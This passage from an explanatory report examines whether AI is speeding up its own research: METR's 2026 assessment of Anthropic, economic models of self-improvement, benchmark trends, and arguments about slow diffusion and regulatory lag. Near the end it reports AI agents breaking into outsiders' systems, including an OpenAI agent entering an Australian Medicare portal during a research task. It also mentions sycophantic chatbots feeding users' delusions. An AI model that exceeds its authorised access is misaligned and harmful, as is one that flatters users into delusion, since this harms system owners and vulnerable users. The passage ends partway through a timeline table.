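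Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an explosion if λ also exceeds β. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, and those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive. When they counted these large experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

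The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for the companies' research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the lower estimate, which is supposed to show how companies changed the number of large experiments they could run, because it fixes that number at the same value for every company and year.

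The one-third figure may also be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their computing power. Ho and Whitfill propose a better test, which is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their progress.

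Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own training material, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI research is closer to programming, so AI could improve itself quickly while progress in medicine stayed slow.

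### How strong the loop is now

The condition on *r* describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with today's mix of people and machines, if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

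- *The return to research effort.* AI software has become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They therefore set this quantity to 1.
- *The gain in ability from more efficient software.* They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points.
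- *The gain in research effort from greater ability.* This is the proportion by which research effort rises for each extra point on the index.

Two of the quantities are 1 and 6.5, so the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product of all three to reach 1. Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

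Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about this third quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the index rose by 16 points. That is 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, and the researchers think the staff probably overestimated the benefit. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating under its own power but may do so soon.

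The conclusion is plausible, but it could easily change. If the return to research effort were 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, during which AI systems have become more useful to researchers. If half of the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent. To make a better estimate, outsiders would need to know how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research, how much computing power they have used for training since 2024, and how much more their researchers achieve with a new model than with the previous one.

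The loop could also weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past software improvements work much better on large computers than on small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms bring no gain until somebody builds a bigger computer, so automated researchers could discover years' worth of algorithms in a month and still have to wait for the hardware.

AI systems could also get rapidly better at improving AI software without getting much better at anything else. Software efficiency would then accelerate, but most employers and courts would notice little change. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the acceleration to extend to other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

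### Signs in the wider economy

All these estimates hold the supply of chips fixed, but better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The chip loop is slower than the software loop because it depends on factories, power stations and customers.

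The economist William Nordhaus looked for this wider kind of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth takes off if computing and information can easily replace ordinary labour and materials. If this were happening, productivity growth should be speeding up, and the owners of capital, such as machines and software, should be receiving a rising share of national income. He tested several such predictions against economic statistics and concluded that a singularity was not near.

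His statistics predate AI systems doing any significant share of AI research, so they can't show how strong the loop is now. National accounts would also be slow to show it, because a few companies could automate most of their own research while employing too few people to affect a country's productivity figures. The earliest evidence would therefore have to come from inside those companies.

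## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, examine how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. The assessment is the most direct public evidence so far on whether AI has started to speed up its own development.

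### Eleven weeks inside the company

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, how much code teams produced, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests.

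In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would leave everyone less time to prepare. But outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about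 some of it.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

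### How much faster

METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

In the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used, each step of a given size on Epoch's index multiplies software efficiency by the same factor. If Anthropic's version behaves the same way, doubling the points gained in a year squares the factor by which efficiency grows that year. A developer whose yearly progress used to be equivalent to a fivefold gain in efficiency would now be making a 25-fold gain.

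The size of the change is much less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate varies a good deal with how METR analyses the benchmarks and which models it includes.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
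| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

At 1.1, hardly anything would have changed. The figure of 1.4 also makes it hard to apply the result to the whole industry. Anthropic may have accelerated more than its rivals, or it may have started from an unusually low rate and then caught up. METR lists the second possibility among the reasons its estimate could be too high, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the doubling did not come from self-improvement.

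The index also favours work that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. Work on well-specified tasks at Anthropic is probably accelerating, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and there is little evidence for anything broader.

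### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that more computing power, the obvious explanation, does not account for the change. Anthropic was using more computing power, but growth in the amount it used for training had not sped up in a way that could explain it.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, meaning the progress above the old rate. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then on the simplest reading it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI adds the remaining 0.8.

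Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but none of these would explain why it lasted so long. This argument by elimination depends on the list of alternatives being complete. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

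For now AI mostly works as an assistant. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. In a 30 November essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

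METR also looked for bottlenecks in the supply of new algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no convincing evidence of any that would stop further progress within 12 months. This finding matters because Ho and Whitfill had calculated that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop a software runaway. But it is one of the less certain findings, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

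### Why self-reports are weak evidence

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's own staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

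METR has long been wary of such figures. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk (METR, 2026). METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger follow-up, which began that August, did not reliably measure the effect of newer tools. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study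 probably missed the people who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

AI can also speed up people's work more than it raises the work's value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made them about three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. People using AI may spend the saved time on things of little value, such as extra charts and tidier code. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

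METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a better method, randomly assigning each participant one of two AI systems so that nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on a single task with an exact score, and METR published it as a lightly reviewed note. Because the experiment compares successive models, it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. But it does measure the difference between the models without relying on participants' opinions of their own productivity.

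### What a doubling requires

A company whose overall progress doubles must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts.

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. To double that total while computing power still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software research, so the speed of that research rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour.

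Cotra gets a range of about four to nine after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. She then raises the figure to around ten because several months of faster research have already used up some of the easier ideas.

Cotra's estimate of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and she finds the agreement striking. But it supports the staff's figure less than it appears to, because her calculation assumes that the pace of progress has doubled. If progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.4, which is METR's figure when other developers' models are included, software has to contribute only 1.8 units, and the same model requires about 3.2 times as much labour. The staff would then be overestimating their productivity by a factor of nearly four.

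### The companies' own figures

AI companies also publish measures of automation. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends that trend and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

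One reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Another is that the share of work automated doesn't measure how much research has sped up, since the first quarter to be automated is probably the easiest and the tasks left to people can become the bottleneck.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct it, and they had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

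Anthropic's statements about its pace of progress changed quickly in the autumn. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In September the company found no sustained doubling, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. By early November it was warning in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed it.

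These positions are closer than they seem. METR included newer models, and a rise from 1.5 to 1.9 is well within the uncertainty of either estimate. People could also disagree about whether a speed-up that had lasted only a year counts as "sustained". McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### What public tests show

Outsiders can look for acceleration in the scores of released models without any company's permission. The most careful attempt is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses four measures: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

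For each measure, Epoch compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Two straight lines usually predicted it best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. But several other curves predicted progress almost as well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

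WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research on its successors, so progress can accelerate sharply because people find a better method. An acceleration like the one Epoch reports therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own improvement unless there is separate evidence about the cause.

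METR's time-horizon series has the same limitation. To measure a horizon, METR gives a model tasks of known length, fits a curve to its success rate, and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon from the same curve, which is much shorter and more useful to a manager deciding which jobs can go unchecked.

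*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update of the series, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but once that spending is a large part of the budget, it can grow no faster than the budget itself.

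The series can't show whether that slowdown has come, because its tasks are too short to measure the best models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. METR then has to estimate that length by extending the curve beyond the longest tasks, and one or two results can change the estimate by many hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by the spring.

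### The case that nothing unusual is happening

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam took the contrary view in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. He read the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. METR's report does not rebut his reading, since it covers a different company and relies heavily on well-specified tasks. A model could improve quickly at such tasks without getting better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

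The report better addresses doubts based on released models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at those could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Their scores continued along the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If there had been only a single jump, scores would have gone back to rising at the old rate, from a higher level.

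This is fairly strong evidence against a single jump, but not against a single change of slope. It also comes from models that nobody outside the company can test.

### A one-time speed-up or a compounding one

In a one-time speed-up, AI tools make research faster, and the pace then stays the same. If the speed-up compounds, each better model speeds up research further, so the next model arrives sooner or improves by more.

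If AI research stayed at twice its old speed for two years, AI's contribution would have been growing throughout, although no runaway had begun. Ideas keep getting harder to find while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so, as Cotra points out, AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. If the tools stopped improving, progress would gradually slow down.

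If the speed-up is compounding, equal gains should take less and less time. Suppose a company now gains ten index points every six months. If that pace reflects a one-time speed-up, the company would gain 20 points in a year and 40 in two. If each ten points instead took 20 per cent less time than the last, it would gain about 23 points in the first year and about 72 over two years. No existing measure is precise enough to reliably distinguish 23 points from 20, so benchmark scores would provide clear proof only after much of the acceleration had already happened.

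Experiments on researchers could give an earlier answer. METR could repeat its pilot with each new AI model, using harder and less tidy tasks, and measure how much faster people work than they did with the previous model. If each new model made people 1.8 times as fast as the last one did, and models kept arriving at the same interval, research effort would be growing exponentially, which in most economic models leads to faster but steady progress. If the gains grew or the intervals shortened, while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, the speed-up would be compounding.

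## The case that society absorbs new technology slowly enough to adjust

A better AI model doesn't change how a hospital treats patients or how a bank approves loans until people there use it. Before that can happen, companies have to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. If that takes decades, society may have time to adjust however fast the models improve.

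Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the best-known case for this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The title misled some readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that their forecast of slow change doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so governments, firms and individuals have many chances to influence the results.

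### Four stages with separate speed limits

Studies of earlier technologies usually distinguish invention, innovation (making useful products) and diffusion (the spread of a technology into ordinary use). Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion in two, which gives four stages. Narayanan (2026) illustrates the four stages with software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference.

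| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Models get better at writing code | Research, computing power and data |
| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models | Making a product reliable enough to use |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which ways of working with agents produce sound software | How quickly people learn |
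| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising work and changing laws, which many people have to agree on |

Speeding up one stage does little to speed up the others. Suppose the four stages took 2, 2, 6 and 20 years, for a total of 30. If better models then arrived instantly, the whole process would still take 28 years. Narayanan claims that adaptation takes decades and has not really begun even in software.

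Developing products is slow partly because they have to work nearly every time. If an AI agent handles 70 per cent of insurance claims correctly but its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check every claim. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of claim, the insurer can give it those and keep the rest. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Similarly, self-driving cars have taken far longer to develop than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road, according to the British magazine Prospect.

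People can also have access to a product and not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that "deployment is not diffusion". But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the type of model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. So developers can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption very quickly.

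Barriers that depend on many organisations acting together are much harder to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems caused by not modernising it are now obvious.

### How factories took up electricity

The standard historical example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why productivity was growing disappointingly slowly while computers and other technologies were advancing quickly.

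*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes older factories in which a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first drove machinery with it in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of David's argument, the change brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. Factory owners had good reason to move slowly, since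 in 1891 steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that needed a lot of power, and the shafts were already there.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work moved between them. Companies also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan says this way of using electricity took 40 years to develop.

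In 1900 steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and by 1929 electric motors provided about 78 per cent. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour of labour grew by about 47 per cent in the thirty years to 1919 and by about 72 per cent in the next ten. Electrification wasn't the only cause, but the timing fits David's explanation.

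This history is only partly reassuring. Factories used electricity for more than thirty years with little visible effect on productivity, and then productivity rose rapidly within a decade. Someone relying on the productivity figures in 1915 would have had little warning of the rise in the 1920s. Disappointing results from AI today therefore don't rule out rapid change later.

AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Electrifying a factory properly often meant replacing a building that had years of use left, and some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s. Most offices can use AI through the computers they already have, and an AI agent can help connect itself to older software. But AI can't make a hospital's departments agree on a new way of working. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defended the comparison between electrification and computerisation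 against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. Neither technology could help with its own installation as AI can, so forty years is a weak guide to how long AI will take.

### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* (2026) reports that the share that had done so rose from 17.7 per cent in January 2026 to 21.7 per cent in July. If it kept gaining four percentage points every six months, it would reach half of all businesses in early 2030. Poleg (2026) points out that comparisons with earlier years are misleading because in November 2025 the bureau widened its question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function.

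*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms were using AI around the start of the year. The survey counts every firm equally, regardless of size, and the firms using AI employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent were using it.

Most of this use was still limited. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. According to a National Academies summary of the survey, 66 per cent used it only to help with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. A firm can therefore count as an adopter long before it reaches the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor call adaptation.

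Programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly, so software should be an early test of whether more activity leads to more useful output. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that code contributions had doubled at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Narayanan's account of software engineering suggests why. Besides writing code, engineers have to decide what to build, test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the same team could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. A 30 per cent rise in releases is consistent with that limit, though the limit will rise if AI learns to do more of the remaining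 work.

The same reasoning helps explain why AI hasn't replaced some of the workers who seemed most exposed. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but Narayanan notes that their numbers have since grown. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it, which protects workers only as long as the job includes parts that the machine can't do.

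### Whether self-improvement would remove the limits

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. But he argued that self-improvement wouldn't automatically lead to superhuman intelligence or put everyone out of work, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.

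Narayanan also expects self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the results, which would leave AI well short of human creativity. His team has tested this by giving agents research questions that people had already answered, but whose answers were not yet published. In the first two case studies, which appeared in the summer of 2026, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, and the engineering that the agents did is a large part of research.

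The argument is weaker if the organisations that use AI are new. A software company that organises itself around AI from the start has no old habits or departments to change, and it can take customers from companies that are still adapting. In the extreme case, AI would run the company. Narayanan calls a future of AI-owned and AI-run companies "already dystopian", even if the AI does what its designers intended, and he wants governments to help prevent it. He and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so some of the speed limits they describe will hold only if people choose to keep them.

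Slow change could also be unlike anything earlier technologies brought. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with those technologies.

### Effects that need no institution

People can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer or a government to approve it, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor give this little weight because many early users were only curious and the total had apparently grown to just 200 million a year later. They are right that this growth is weak evidence of how quickly companies will change. But even a rare harm can affect many people. If one in a thousand of those 200 million users came to depend on a chatbot in a damaging way, that would be 200,000 people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that the spread of AI companions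 took most observers by surprise, as did "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot that agrees with everything seems to feed a user's delusions.

AI agents can also affect organisations that have never adopted AI, so slow adoption does not protect an organisation from them. In several incidents in 2026, agents got into outsiders' computer systems. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses a June breach of an Australian government health portal, as well as the break-in at Hugging Face.

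The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is affecting employment slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and on how well society prepares.

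### Threats and defences at different speeds

Attackers may gain more than defenders even if AI helps both with their research. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows that designing vaccines faster might not help much. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, but Americans outside the trials couldn't get it until December. An AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days of those eleven months. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubled every week would pass a million within 14 weeks, long before a vaccine on that schedule became available.

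Narayanan and Kapoor note that someone planning a biological attack also has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. These obstacles give governments time to detect and stop an attack, but they no longer help once a virus is spreading.

Chan and colleagues treat computer security as a contrary case, because much of the work of both attackers and defenders is digital and AI can speed it up equally. Earlier tools give this view some support. Fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they were used mainly by defenders, who had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping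 sites.

However, finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation until somebody corrects it and the organisation installs the correction. A large technology company may install it within hours, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to check that the update doesn't break anything. The slow adoption that gives workers time to adjust therefore leaves some organisations exposed for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. They also think the models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

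### Where slow diffusion gives time

Slow diffusion gives society the most time where an institution has to agree before AI has much effect and can change course if the results are bad. This is true of most medical care, teaching, court work and heavy industry, where adjustment will probably take many years. Society has less time in finance and information services, where most of the largest firms already use AI. Workers and governments still have to use that time to adjust, and lawmaking is also slow.

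Slow adoption gives society little or no time to deal with harms from chatbots that people use privately, attacks on poorly defended computers, or an engineered epidemic that has already begun. It also does little to slow AI research. Developers can use a new model before anyone else, their work is mostly digital, and they know their own procedures better than they know any customer's. They can go through all four stages inside one company while their customers are still at the second or third. Slow adoption by customers could restrain developers only indirectly, by leaving them too little revenue or investment to pay for more computing power.

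## How long laws and institutions take to respond

Slow adoption can give society years to adjust, but only if governments use the time. The fear that they won't is much older than AI. Its modern form is the pacing problem, the gap between how fast technology changes and how fast the laws and institutions that govern it can follow. Vinge's conclusion about adaptation depends on such a gap, but he gave little argument for it.

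### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its first well-known name, cultural lag, in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. In modern times an invention often comes first, and laws, customs and organisations adjust later. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes this delay as a period of disequilibrium. An encyclopedia article, *Cultural Lag*, gives his classic example, in which road builders took years to catch up with much faster cars. Ogburn thought that parts of a culture other than technology could also lead, and wrote that religion drove change in the rest of the culture in the early years of Buddhism in India.

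Some lags lasted decades. A 1924 review of Ogburn's book, also titled *Social Change*, lists compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws as late adjustments to industrial life. Ogburn looked at industrial accidents. Machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states didn't pass workers' compensation laws until the 1910s, too late to help those already injured.

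In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler applied the idea to individuals. Jefferson Public Radio's *The Singularity Is Not Near—It’s Already Here* quotes his definition of future shock as the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time". Because this claim is about psychology, it could be true even in a country whose lawmakers act very quickly. It also suggests a limit that better procedures can't remove, since voters and officials have to understand a change before they can agree on how to respond.

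In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, explained why acting quickly might not be enough. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, some doctors objected when American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, but strong evidence about low doses of lead took decades to gather. By then engines and refineries relied on it, and the United States did not complete its ban for road vehicles until 1996. Collingridge advised keeping technologies flexible and decisions reversible, so that people could learn from small mistakes.

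The phrase "pacing problem" became common among lawyers after Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and his colleagues used it in the subtitle of a 2011 book. Marchant argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, outdated rules govern some technologies and no rules govern others. If technology speeds up, the gap between technology and law can grow even when legal institutions work as fast as before.

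### Noticing the problem

Before a new rule can change anything, officials have to notice a problem, agree to act, draft the rule, hire people who understand it, and enforce it. A delay at any stage holds up the later ones. In a recent Australian case, most of the delay came before any official knew there was a problem, although much of the debate is about slow parliaments.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The table adds the public announcement and the parliamentary hearing from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

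| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
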